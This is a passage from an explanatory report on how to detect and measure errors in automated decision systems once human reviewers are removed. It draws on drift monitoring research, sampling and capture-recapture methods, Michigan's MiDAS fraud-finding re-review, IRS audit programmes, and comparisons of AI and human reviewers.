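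*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers rely on measures like this even though the measures correlate only weakly with real losses in performance. Few people have tested whether such monitoring works in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 gave no formal evaluation, and only nine evaluated the monitoring in live use.

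### Changes in the claims and changes in the right answers

Statisticians write P(X) for the distribution of the recorded details, X, across all claims, and P(Y|X) for the probability that a claim with particular details deserves a particular answer, Y. The influx of seasonal workers changes P(X). *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) calls a change in P(X) alone "virtual drift" and a change in P(Y|X) alone "real drift". Virtual drift can still do harm, as the rise from 4% to 6% shows.

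As an example of real drift, suppose a court rules on 1 July that the office must count seasonal pay only in the weeks a claimant worked. The same kinds of people keep applying with the same details, and the program keeps refusing the same share of them, but some refusals that would have been correct in June are now wrong. If the ruling makes the decision wrong in another 3% of all claims, the error rate immediately rises from 4% to 7%.

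A monitor that reads only the claims cannot detect a new rule that changes the right answers but not the distribution of claims. If the claims X have the same distribution in July as in June, so does any number T(X) the monitor calculates from them. Adding the program's scores and confidence does not help, because an unchanged program calculates those from X as well. A second program does not help either, unless someone has updated it with the new rule.

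Reviewers who had read the ruling could have caught these errors, because they had information that was not in X. Once the reviewers leave, the office's final decisions depend on X alone.

A program that has always been wrong may show no drift of either kind. Robodebt relied on averaged income from the start, so its debts could have looked much the same from one year to the next. Stable records indicate only that a program is probably behaving as it used to, so an investigator also needs evidence that its earlier results were right.

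### A test on 1.37 million loans

*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) tested four label-free monitors on loans made through the US lender Lending Club between 2008 and 2018. A simple model trained on the 2008 loans predicted which borrowers would default, and the monitors compared each later year with 2008. Two monitors calculated the population stability index (PSI), one for the borrowers' details and one for the model's scores. The other two measured the uncertainty of the predictions (their entropy) and the shift in the distribution of the model's confidence (a Kolmogorov–Smirnov, or KS, distance).

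Solozobov also damaged copies of the data. In one copy, random noise distorted the borrowers' incomes and two measures of their debt, which mainly changes P(X). Another copy had the same noise, but Solozobov also switched some of the recorded outcomes between "defaulted" and "repaid". In the last, only the outcomes changed, so P(Y|X) moved and P(X) did not. These are the readings for 2013:

| Data | Score PSI | Details PSI | Entropy | Confidence KS |
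|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |
| Noise in borrowers' details | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| Same noise, 20% of outcomes switched | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| No noise, 25% of outcomes switched | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |

In the last row, a quarter of the right answers have changed, but every reading is the same as for undamaged data. This was true in all ten years. The design guarantees this result because none of the monitors uses the outcomes, and Solozobov presents it as a check that the software behaves as the theory requires.

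Even on undamaged data, all four monitors were already past their alarm thresholds in 2013 and stayed there in every later year, because borrowers and lending standards had changed since 2008. Since the alarms were already on, they could not signal a new problem. The added noise even lowered the entropy and KS readings, which a manager might have mistaken for an improvement. Solozobov could isolate the effect of the noise only by subtracting the readings for undamaged data, and a real office has no undamaged copy. The test was deliberately harsh, though, because nobody retrained the model or updated the comparison year for a decade.

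### The best that any such monitor could do

Inputs rarely stay exactly the same. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proves a limit that also covers inputs that move a little. The paper is about programs that rank stocks, but its reasoning applies to any monitor that reads only a fixed program's inputs or numbers calculated from them. Suppose the monitor must tell healthy periods from failing ones. Its balanced accuracy is the average of its success rates on the two kinds of period, and

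Balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + δ)

Here δ measures how much the inputs differ between the two periods, from 0 if their distributions are identical to 1 if they do not overlap. At δ = 0 the limit is 50%, no better than a coin toss, and at δ = 0.1 it is 55%. The limit applies to drift measures, confidence, disagreement between fixed programs and totals accumulated over many days. Sanderink concludes that a monitor can be guaranteed to keep some power at δ = 0 only if it uses information about outcomes.

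The limit is less severe than it may look, because δ describes a whole batch of inputs. A slight shift in each of several thousand claims can add up to a large δ. In Sanderink's test on batches of 10,000 images, a summary of predicted errors detected visible corruption with an AUROC of 0.955, meaning that a failing batch had a 95.5% chance of getting a higher warning score than a healthy one. When Sanderink kept the images but changed the correct labels, the AUROC was exactly 0.500, which is no better than chance.

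Many real changes leave a trace in the inputs. Tziouvaras, Fortuna and colleagues (2025), in *Label-Free Concept Drift Assessment for Reliable AI in Emerging Wireless Applications*, built two detectors for wireless networks that scored between 0.80 and 1.00 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The drift in their tests came from new locations and new kinds of fault, which altered the radio signals as well as the right answers. A benefits office might see similar changes in its inputs during a recession, but it would see none after a court ruling that changed only the right answers.

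### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Some programs attach a probability to each decision. If p is the probability that a refusal is right, an office can estimate its wrongful refusals without examining any files:

Expected wrongful refusals = Σ (1 − p), summed over all refused claims

*Machine-learning classification of astronomical sources* (2022) uses sums of this kind to estimate how well a classifier performs when nobody knows the true answers. These sums work only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 90% of the decisions given a 90% chance of being right are right.

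In the benefits office, 26,000 of the 30,000 refusals are correct, or 86.7%. If the program reports an average confidence of 95%, the formula gives 1,500 wrongful refusals instead of the actual 4,000. Such overconfidence is common, as Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. The usual remedy is to adjust the probabilities until they match the program's accuracy on labelled cases, then apply the same adjustment to new cases.

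Adjusting confidence the same way for all decisions can make the estimate worse for rare types of answer, because programs often assign too much confidence to common answers and too little to rare ones. Li and colleagues therefore adjust each type of answer separately, and report that this and other improvements reduced the estimation error by 43% in real-world classification tasks. They mainly tested changes in how images were taken, such as different equipment, which do not alter the right answer for a given patient.

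The benefits office has no labels to calibrate against. But suppose it had kept some from last year and calibrated its program perfectly. After the court ruling, the claims and the program are unchanged, so the average confidence is still 86.7% and the estimate is still 4,000, although the true number is now 7,000.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves more generally that the same labelled data from before a change and the same unlabelled inputs from after it can fit two different error rates, depending on the kind of change. Every method of estimating accuracy from such data therefore relies on an assumption about the change.

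Leest and colleagues measured what happens when that assumption is wrong, using a program that predicts which customers will leave a music-streaming service. Recorded listening may fall because people are listening less, which makes them more likely to leave, or because a database fault is filling in zeros. The researchers estimated the program's F1 score with one method that assumes the customers have changed and another that assumes the recording has changed.

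| What really changed | Average error, assuming changed customers | Average error, assuming changed recording |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording | 0.16 | 0.05 |

The F1 score ranges only from 0 to 1, so an estimate that is off by 0.41 is useless. In a benefits office, a fall in recorded earnings could come from a recession or from a broken connection to the tax office. An engineer can often tell which by inspecting the connection.

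Confidence can still be useful if someone keeps supplying labels. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, monitored a filter that blocks harmful exchanges with a chatbot. They used the filter's internal state to estimate how likely each verdict was to be wrong, and raised an alarm when doubtful verdicts became more common. The monitor detected all ten kinds of harmful material they added, with the added material making up a median of 11.5% of traffic at detection. Each alarm prompts a round of new labels to recalibrate the estimates.

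### Disagreement and contradiction

A second model can reveal mistakes that the first model makes confidently. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) used a second language model to measure how improbable the first model's answers were. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this measure detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty.

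Agreement between two models is much weaker evidence, since both can make the same mistake. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that up to 37% of the statements two models both accepted were false.

The same study also uses inconsistent answers to prove, without any labels, that a model has made errors. The researchers ask a model separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. The benefits office could submit pairs of test claims that differ only in a detail the law treats as irrelevant, such as the order of two employers on the form. If the program grants one and refuses the other, at least one decision is wrong.

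Unlike a drift monitor, this test can expose a program that has been wrong since its first day, but it gives only a minimum count of errors. Contradictions revealed between 30% and 78% of the false statements that both models accepted in their written answers. In the rest, at least one model accepted the false statement and rejected the true one, which looks the same as a correct answer without labels. A program that averages everybody's wages in the same way would also pass, because it is consistently wrong.

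### Finding the date when the check ended

Monitoring the program's inputs and scores cannot reveal the loss of the reviewers, because they acted after the program had decided. Any trace of their departure is in the final decisions. The program refuses 30% of claims. The reviewers used to reverse 2,800 of these refusals a year, which lowered the final refusal rate to 27.2%, and without them it is 30%. If the database stores the program's recommendation separately from the final decision, an investigator can count the cases where the two differ. If only the final decisions survive, the investigator can look for a sudden rise in the refusal rate.

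The office decides about 2,000 claims a week. By chance alone, its weekly refusal rate would have a standard error of √(0.272 × 0.728 ÷ 2,000), or 1.0 percentage point. (In an office whose refusals rose from 20% to 22.8%, it would be 0.9 points.) The rise is therefore nearly three standard errors in the first week. Over four weeks the standard error falls to 0.5 points, which makes the rise easy to detect.

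Statisticians often watch for such a rise with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Each week, the office subtracts 28.6%, the midpoint between the old and new refusal rates, from that week's rate and adds the result to a running total. If the total becomes negative, the office resets it to zero. Before the reviewers leave, the total keeps returning to zero. Afterwards it grows by an average of 1.4 percentage points a week, so an alarm set at 3 points would usually go off in about three weeks.

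An investigator can later estimate when the refusal rate changed by trying each week as the possible date, averaging the weekly rates before and after it, and choosing the date for which the rates are closest overall to the average on their own side. With a change this large, only about 8% of weeks would by chance be closer to the wrong average, so the estimate should usually be within a week of the true date. If payroll records also show that ten reviewers left at that time, the two findings support each other.

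This search always produces a date, even when nothing changed. *Bayesian Model Averaging with Change Points to Assess the Impact of Vaccination* tests a more elaborate method on simulated disease counts. When a series contained no change, the method correctly reported none in only 69% of cases. When the change was small, the estimated date could be off by up to a year.

It is therefore better to report a range of dates than a single one. Hore and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal changepoint localization*, test each candidate date by shuffling the earlier observations among themselves and the later ones among themselves. At the true date, shuffling should make no systematic difference, because order doesn't matter within a stable period. The method discards any date at which the original order stands out from the shuffled versions. The remaining dates include the true one with a chosen probability,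 such as 95%, provided there was exactly one change and the data on both sides of it were stable, without patterns such as refusals rising every winter.

If an alarm determined when the data end, locating the change requires a different calculation, as Saha and Ramdas (2026) show in *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection*. Their guarantee holds only if the alarm followed a real change, and the data up to the alarm may not show whether it did.

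### What the reviewers were doing before the step

A sudden change in refusals does not show whether decisions became worse. Suppose the program wrongly grants 4,000 claims a year and wrongly refuses another 4,000. The table shows four possible histories for an office with no record of its checks.

| What the reviewers did each year | Refusals with check | Refusals without | Wrong decisions with check | Wrong decisions without |
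|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected 2,800 wrongful refusals | 27.2% | 30% | 5,200 | 8,000 |
| Reversed 2,800 correct refusals by mistake | 27.2% | 30% | 10,800 | 8,000 |
| Corrected 2,800 wrongful refusals and 2,800 wrongful grants | 30% | 30% | 2,400 | 8,000 |
| Approved everything | 30% | 30% | 8,000 | 8,000 |

The first two histories produce the same step, though decisions got worse in one and better in the other. Removing the most effective reviewers in the table produces no step, because their corrections to grants and refusals balanced. An investigator may still detect the removal by looking at one kind of claim at a time. For example, refusals of cannery workers might have risen in the same week that refusals of self-employed people fell.

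The step also can't be seen if the surviving data begin after it. An office that replaced its database in the same month as it dismissed its reviewers might have records only from April onwards, with a steady refusal rate of 30%. A gradual loss is hard to detect because the change in any one week is so small. If the reviewers' attention faded over two years, the 2.8-point rise would be less than 0.03 points a week, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of a slow change in the economy.

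### Other changes at the same time

An office that removes its reviewers often changes other things too. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* explains that a single series of measurements is rarely unambiguous, because a publicised incident may lead to several reforms at about the same time. The reorganisation can also affect how records are kept. A checklist reproduced in *Effectiveness of brief interventions* includes the question of whether the change under study was likely to affect data collection. If the reviewers used to enter withdrawn claims as "closed" and the program enters them as "refused", recorded refusals rise without anyone losing a benefit.

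Older data help to rule out a trend that was already under way. *How Do You Know Which Health Care Effectiveness Research You Can Trust?* describes patient-safety campaigns that took credit for a fall in hospital deaths that had already begun. A comparison group helps to rule out events that affect everyone. *Impact of removal and restriction of me-too medicines* compares the area around a hospital that restricted certain drugs with a similar area in the same public health service. If refusals rose by 2.8 points in the benefits office and by 0.5 points in a neighbouring office that kept its reviewers, the best estimate of the effect of removing reviewers is 2.3 points, assuming that the two offices would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

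The program may also have changed without the office's knowledge, especially if it relies on a language model that another company runs. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly tests of 189 such services over more than four months. The researchers found 37 suspected changes in 29 of them. They asked some of the providers about the changes, and two replied that they could not share details.

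The program's scores can help distinguish these explanations. A recession changes the claims and usually the scores, and a new model is likely to change the scores even if the claims stay the same. The departure of the reviewers changes neither. If final refusals jump in a week when the claims and scores look the same as before, the cause is probably a change in what happens after the program scores a claim. The office may have lost the check, or a manager may have lowered the score at which it refuses people. Both changes would affect borderline claims, because the reviewers opened only doubtful refusals, so the investigator would need the software history to tell them apart.

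## Measuring again with samples, second reviewers and planted errors

The benefits office's records may show when the check ended, but not how many of this year's refusals are wrong. To estimate that, someone has to re-review a sample of past cases, examining each file and deciding it again. Re-review produces new labels, and because the office picks the cases, those labels need not depend on who complained or which refusals looked doubtful.

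### Random samples

Experienced officials re-examine a random sample of 400 of the year's 100,000 decisions and find 16 wrongful refusals, or 4%. A different random sample of 400 might have contained 10 or 22, so the office should also report a range. The 95% confidence interval here is 2.5% to 6.4%, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples. At those rates, between 2,500 and 6,400 people are wrongly refused each year.

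The width of the interval depends on how many files the officials read and hardly at all on how many decisions the office makes. If the office made ten million decisions a year, 400 files would still give almost the same interval. Halving the width takes four times as many files. For example, 64 wrongful refusals in 1,600 files would give an interval of 3.1% to 5.1%.

The office can estimate wrongful refusals more precisely from 400 files if it draws them all from the 30,000 refusals, since a granted claim cannot be a wrongful refusal. The officials would then expect to find about 53 errors, which gives a range of 3,100 to 5,100 people wrongly refused. They would need a second sample to learn about claims wrongly granted.

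The officials should decide each claim before they see the program's answer, or automation bias may lead them to agree with it. They also need the means of checking that the old reviewers had, such as a contact at the tax office, or they will approve the program's refusals of cannery workers' claims. A sample of final decisions measures escapes, the errors that remain after any review, and these match the program's own errors only if nobody corrects refusals before they take effect.

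### Rare and serious errors

A sample without errors does not show that the program makes none. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors in 300 files would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 clean files rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1%. Statisticians call the general formula the rule of three:

Highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of files

Thirty clean files, which a busy manager might find reassuring, are compatible with an error rate of nearly 10%.

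If the program confuses ten claimants a year with dead people of the same name and refuses them everything, the error affects one decision in 10,000. A sample of 400 has only a 4% chance of including any such case. For a 95% chance, officials would have to read about 26,000 files.

Targeting takes much less work. If the program refused 500 claims because of a match with the death register, officials can check all 500 and find every error of this kind. But they can target only the kinds of error that someone has already thought of.

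An office can combine the two approaches by sampling some groups more heavily, provided it weights the results by group size. Suppose officials read 200 of 2,000 refusals of seasonal workers and find 100 wrong, then read 280 of the other 28,000 refusals and find 30 wrong. That implies about 1,000 wrongful refusals in the first group and 3,000 in the second, or 4,000 in total. Pooling the samples without weighting them would give an error rate of 27% (130 of 480 files) and an estimate of more than 8,000 wrongful refusals.

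### Sampling what a system passed over

Some systems select cases for people to examine and drop the rest, so nobody reads the cases they wrongly drop. Li, Sha and Chen (2026) faced this problem in *TensorBound* when they collected reports of one type of fault in the software that runs AI models. Language models screened 7,509 public records, passed on 780 and excluded 6,729. Human reviewers later confirmed 264 of the 780 as examples of the fault.

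To estimate what the models had missed, two people independently read 600 randomly chosen exclusions without seeing the models' decisions. They found four reports of the fault.

Estimated misses = 6,729 × 4 ÷ 600 ≈ 45

The 95% interval is wide, from 14 to 111, because it rests on four cases. The 600 records came in three batches of 200, which contained zero, three and one of these cases. Reading only the first batch would have led a team to estimate no misses, and reading only the second would have led it to estimate 101.

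The models had correctly excluded 99.3% of the sampled records, above the researchers' target of 95%. But only about 4% of all the records described the fault, so a screen that excluded every record would also have met the target. The share of faults that the models passed on is a more useful measure. They passed on 264 out of about 309, or 85%, with an interval of 70% to 95%.

The benefits office could have taken such a sample while its reviewers were still there. They left 20,000 refusals unopened, so the total number of wrongful refusals could have been from 2,800 to 22,800. In a random sample of 400 unopened files, officials would have expected to find about 16 errors. That implies 800 errors among the unopened files and 3,600 altogether. The true total was 4,000 because the reviewers had also missed 400 errors in files they opened, which a sample of unopened files cannot detect.

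### Two reviewers and the errors both miss

Re-reviewers will also miss errors. If two of them read the same files separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate of how many they missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of animal populations.

One reviewer finds 60 wrongful refusals and the other finds 50, of which 30 are the same. The second reviewer caught 30 of the first one's 60, which suggests a catch rate of one half. If 50 is half of all the errors, there are 100:

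Total errors ≈ 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

Between them the reviewers found 80 different errors, so both missed about 20. Chance alone makes the total uncertain by about 15 either way.

The calculation assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to find an error the first reviewer found than any other error. This assumption fails if both reviewers are unable to recognise the same kind of error. If the files also contain 50 cannery cases that neither reviewer can recognise, the counts are still 60, 50 and 30 and the estimate is still 100, but the true total is 150 and the reviewers have missed 70.

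Errors that are only hard to find can also cause this problem. Suppose there are 100 errors, half easy to find and half hard, and two reviewers each catch 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each finds 50 errors, 41 of which the other also finds, so the estimated total is 61. Together they have found 59, so they would conclude that they had missed only two of the 41 errors they actually missed.

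If one specialist looks mainly at earnings and the other at identity, they will have few findings in common and the estimated total will be too high. Two officials with the same training are more likely to produce an estimate that is too low, and a language model used as the second reviewer may miss the same errors as they do.

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits samples of tax returns to estimate how much tax people fail to pay, but some examiners find more than others. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) explains that the IRS compares examiners who audited the same kinds of income, then raises the results to what a hypothetical best examiner would have found. For tax years 2014 to 2016, this adjustment increased the estimated loss from individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year.

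Like capture-recapture, this method leaves out whatever every examiner misses, although it compares examiners across different returns. In one pilot, the IRS had two groups of examiners look independently at returns with incomes above $30 million. The specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally identified different potential problems than the regular examiners did. The adjustment can also be too large if the examiners who report the most violations are reporting some that did not happen. IRS officials told GAO that it is unclear whether the result is too high or too low, and that this is hard to test in the field because the agency cannot audit the same taxpayer twice.

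### Planted errors

An office can also estimate what its reviewers miss by planting errors in the files. The purpose differs from that of test cases for staff still in post, because here the planted errors serve to correct the count from a re-review. Say the office mixes in 50 files with known errors, and the reviewers find 25 of them along with 50 real errors. If they are equally good at finding both kinds, they have found half of each:

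Real errors ≈ real errors found ÷ share of planted errors found = 50 ÷ 0.5 = 100

With only 50 planted errors, the true number could easily be anywhere from about 80 to 140.

The planted errors have to be as hard to find as the real ones. If the office plants impossible dates of birth, the reviewers might find 45 of the 50 planted errors. The office would then estimate a total of 56 real errors from the same 50 that the reviewers found, and believe that they had missed only six.

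Planting realistic errors takes work. For a cannery case, the office needs someone at the tax office ready to give an answer that fits the invented file. The office could model its planted errors on mistakes former reviewers describe, or on refusals it later reversed on appeal. These are all kinds of error somebody already knows about, so the estimate may still leave out unknown kinds.

### Michigan's re-review

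Michigan's unemployment agency re-examined every unappealed fraud finding from October 2013 to August 2015, rather than a sample.

The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* describes how the agency's program, MiDAS, could reach such a finding without staff. When MiDAS detected a discrepancy in a claimant's earnings, it sent a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to reply if they had chosen electronic letters and 14 if they received paper. If a claimant didn't reply, the program concluded that they had committed fraud on purpose. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same conclusion, even when the claimant also said that the mistake was unintentional. The program usually made these decisions at night.

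The agency's director switched off the automatic decisions around August 2015, after staff told her that the program was finding fraud too often, according to the same court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. Staff began re-examining the findings the next year, but the number of cases was hard to establish. The agency put it at about 50,000 in February 2017, in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017). By August it had re-examined 62,784, and people had appealed against another 4,955.

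The early reversal rates were higher than the final ones. FOX 17 (2016) reported that the agency said it had overturned 93% of the first 22,427 cases, and the Associated Press (2017) described these as cases the program had decided alone. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency gave the interim figure for cases with some staff involvement, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency gave the final figures. The last column is calculated by subtraction, assuming the final totals include all the earlier cases.

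| | First cases re-examined | Reversed | All cases | Reversed | Reversed among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 22,427 | 93% | 40,195 | 85% | 75% |
| Staff involved | 14,454 | 47.5% | 22,589 | 44% | 38% |

In both rows, the cases staff re-examined first were worse than the later ones, and nothing suggests that the agency chose them at random. The final figures imply an overall reversal rate of 70%. A random sample of 400 files would have measured this rate to within about five percentage points, long before the work was finished. But it would not have identified the people outside the sample whose findings were wrong, so staff still had to open every file. The agency said it was refunding more than $20.8 million as a result of the review. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that a state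 court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024.

Appeals gave much less information. Only about 7% of the fraud findings went to appeal.

The agency said that in most reversals, the person had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. MiDAS could not judge intent. Officials who checked only for overpayment would have reported a much lower error rate from the same files.

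The 44% is also a poor measure of human checking. The agency said in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) that those cases included staff involvement and contact with the claimant. But the court found that staff could decide cases using the same "logic trees" as the program. For example, an examiner opened Patti Jo Cahoo's file, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She did not reply. Under the rule, not replying counted as fraud, and a year later the agency found that she had committed fraud and demanded $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty.

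It is also not always clear whether a person or the program made a decision. An agency witness testified that an examiner had decided the case of another claimant, Kristen Mendyk. But the court noted that the word "batch", which marked automatic steps, appeared beside each stage of the decision. The stages followed one another within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. If the agency classified other cases the same way, it attributed some of the program's findings to staff.

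We therefore cannot infer from the gap between 85% and 44% what independent reviewers would have caught. The re-review also did not cover the years before MiDAS. One clue to how staff worked then is that consultants advised the agency to reverse a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination" because it seemed too punitive. That reluctance may have prevented some wrong findings, but nobody measured how many.

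### A baseline that grows old

A re-review can serve as the baseline for later years if someone repeats it. The IRS began its random audits in 1964 and usually ran them every three years, according to the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Closing the gap* (2007). Taxpayers had to produce documents for every item on the return. The Congressional Research Service (2023) explains that many found this burdensome and that opposition in Congress led the IRS to adopt a different programme in 2000. The last old study covered 1988 and the first new one covered 2001, so the agency mostly had to project from old results for the twelve tax years in between.

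GAO gives the approximate size of the newer samples:

| Tax year | Returns audited |
|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 |
| 2006 to 2015 | 12,500 to 14,200 a year |
| 2016 | 3,400 |
| 2017 and 2018 | 4,000 a year |
| 2019 | 8,000 |
| 2020 | 1,500 |
| 2021 | 4,000 |

Results also arrive late. The IRS published its estimate for 2014 to 2016 in October 2022. A year later it projected that taxpayers had failed to pay $688 billion on time for 2021, generally assuming they had complied at the same rates as in 2014 to 2016. The projection therefore could not show whether people had become less honest since then. A benefits office that carries last year's error rate forward could miss a rise in errors for the same reason.

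Smaller samples also make the estimates less precise. The IRS used to audit more than 2,500 returns a year that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. It now audits fewer than 500, which alone more than doubles the margin of error for this group. Of the 4,000 returns for 2021, the IRS chose 2,500 because its models predicted a large change in the tax due. These returns are useful for finding unpaid tax, but without careful weighting they would make taxpayers as a whole look less compliant than they are. GAO found that no set of documents contained everything an analyst would need to run the selection models. If the IRS loses track of how likely each return was to enter the sample, it cannot weight the results correctly.

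The research unit that produces these estimates has also lost 63 employees who had worked on AI full-time or part-time, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). FedScoop reports that officials expect a smaller enforcement staff to carry out fewer audits and collect less data.

### What re-review cannot recover

If the benefits office still has files from before its reviewers left, officials can re-examine a sample of those too. If they found that 1.2% of the old decisions were wrongful refusals, compared with 4% now, that would be good evidence that more people are losing money they are due. It would not show what share of the program's mistakes the reviewers caught. The program might have had a 4% error rate with reviewers catching 70% of its mistakes, a 12% error rate with reviewers catching 90%, or a 1.2% error rate with no working check. To tell these possibilities apart,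 the office needs the program's original recommendations, or a copy of the old program that it can run again on the old claims.

Some facts were available only at the time of the original review. A reviewer who telephoned the cannery in June could speak to the foreman, but by the re-review the cannery may have closed. In Michigan, employers often would not supply the weekly wage figures that could have settled a case, and the agency then reversed the fraud finding. This was fair to claimants, since the agency could not prove its accusation, but it means some reversals reflect missing evidence rather than a known mistake. If the agency had let findings stand whenever evidence was missing, its reversal rate would have been lower.

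An office can count such cases separately instead of adding them to either total. If officials re-examine 400 decisions and find 16 wrongful refusals, 360 correct decisions and 24 that nobody can now settle, the error rate in the sample is between 4% and 10%. The opposite problem arises when officials have information that wasn't available for the original decision. In 7.5% of the reversals that Michigan had counted by May 2017, the deciding information had arrived after the original decision, so even a careful reviewer might have made the same mistake at the time.

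Standards also change, as Michigan's did on wage averaging, so officials can judge each file twice, once under the rules in force at the time and once under today's. The first judgment shows how well the program or its reviewers followed the rules they had, and the second shows who may deserve a remedy now. This works only if someone can still say what the old rules were. The unwritten part of the standard, which reviewers worked out case by case, may have been lost when they left.

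### Offices that kept their reviewers

An organisation with several offices may have removed its reviewers from only some of them. An office that kept the check can then supply part of the missing comparison. Officials draw random samples of final decisions from both offices and re-examine them without knowing which office each file came from. If both use the same program on similar claims,

Catch rate ≈ 1 − (escape rate with the check ÷ escape rate without it)

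With escape rates of 1.2% and 4%, the catch rate is 70%. The samples have to be large to narrow this estimate. If officials read 2,000 files from each office and find 24 and 80 wrongful refusals, the catch rate probably lies between 53% and 81%. With 400 files from each office and counts of 5 and 16, it could be anywhere from about 15% to 88%.

The comparison fails if the offices differ in ways that affect the program's error rate. For example, head office may have let one town keep its reviewers because it had a small caseload with few seasonal workers, and the program's error rate there may be only 2%. An escape rate of 1.2% would then mean that the reviewers catch 40% of the errors, not 70%. If that office stores the program's recommendations, officials can re-examine a sample of them to measure the error rate directly.

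Even a sound comparison measures only the reviewers who stayed, who may be better or worse than those who left and may know nothing about the cannery. The comparison can also understate the value of the check. When the remaining reviewers notice a fault and warn the programmers, the repair helps both offices, so the difference between them doesn't reflect the benefit of the warning.

Later outcomes, such as hospital admissions or tax assessments, are harder to compare than re-reviewed files because people's responses to a program can change them. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, describe a program that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors may arrange extra appointments for those at high risk. If the appointments keep some of these patients out of hospital, correct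 warnings look like false alarms. As one remedy, they consider assigning patients to the extra appointment at random, so that the prediction no longer determines who receives it.

An organisation that has not yet decided where to remove reviewers could choose the offices at random. With enough offices, systematic differences between those that lose reviewers and those that keep them would be unlikely. An organisation that has already removed reviewers everywhere could bring back human review for a random tenth of its claims and compare the results with the rest. This would show what a check can catch today, but the new reviewers would have to find out about the cannery themselves.

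## Whether AI reviewers can take the place of the missing people

If people reviewed a random tenth of the benefits office's claims, they would have to examine about 3,000 refusals a year. A language model could read all 30,000, including those the old reviewers never had time to open, and it would not tire. An office that has lost its reviewers may well ask whether a model could do their job and also supply the missing labels.

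### AI reviews against paid experts

Some of the best evidence that AI reviewers can replace people comes from scientific peer review. In October 2026, King and Worthington compared human and AI reviews of 124 papers that academics had sent to a Harvard service for comments before submitting them to a journal. The service picks outside experts, pays them well and asks them to read the whole paper. It supplied 134 human reviews, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the reviews they received as high or very high quality.

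Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once using the human reviewers' instructions and no tools, and once using a specially written prompt and web access. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the reviews. The AI reviews won by wide margins on every criterion. They cited no invented sources and made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate.

An AI judge may rate AI reviews higher simply because of their style. King and Worthington tested for this by rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style and checking each review's claims against the paper. They also asked former journal editors to judge a sample, and the editors preferred the AI reviews too. Li still objects that AI models reason alike, and that editors who have not read a paper closely cannot judge a review's scientific depth. Rewriting the human reviews does not fully answer the first objection, because two models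 may select the same points as worth making, regardless of wording.

Surveys of authors are more mixed. Li cites one study in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. At the AAAI-26 conference, which added an AI review to each of nearly 23,000 papers, authors preferred the AI reviews in more categories but complained of nitpicking and weak judgement of the big picture.

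Li accepts that AI is good at finding errors, which is most of a benefits reviewer's job. But a claimant's file, unlike a scientific paper, may not contain most of what its reviewer needs. A model cannot determine from the file alone when the cannery's employees worked, so the office would have to give it the tax office's records or a way to send questions. King and Worthington also did not measure whether the AI reviews led to better papers. The equivalent measure for the benefits office is whether fewer entitled people go without money.

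### Meta's replacement of its moderators

Meta is replacing human reviewers on a much larger scale. Meta (2026) reported in March that in early tests its newer AI systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. The company planned to introduce the systems over "the next few years", wherever they consistently did better than its existing methods, and to rely less on outside contractors. Experts would keep evaluating the systems, and people would still have a key role in appeals over disabled accounts.

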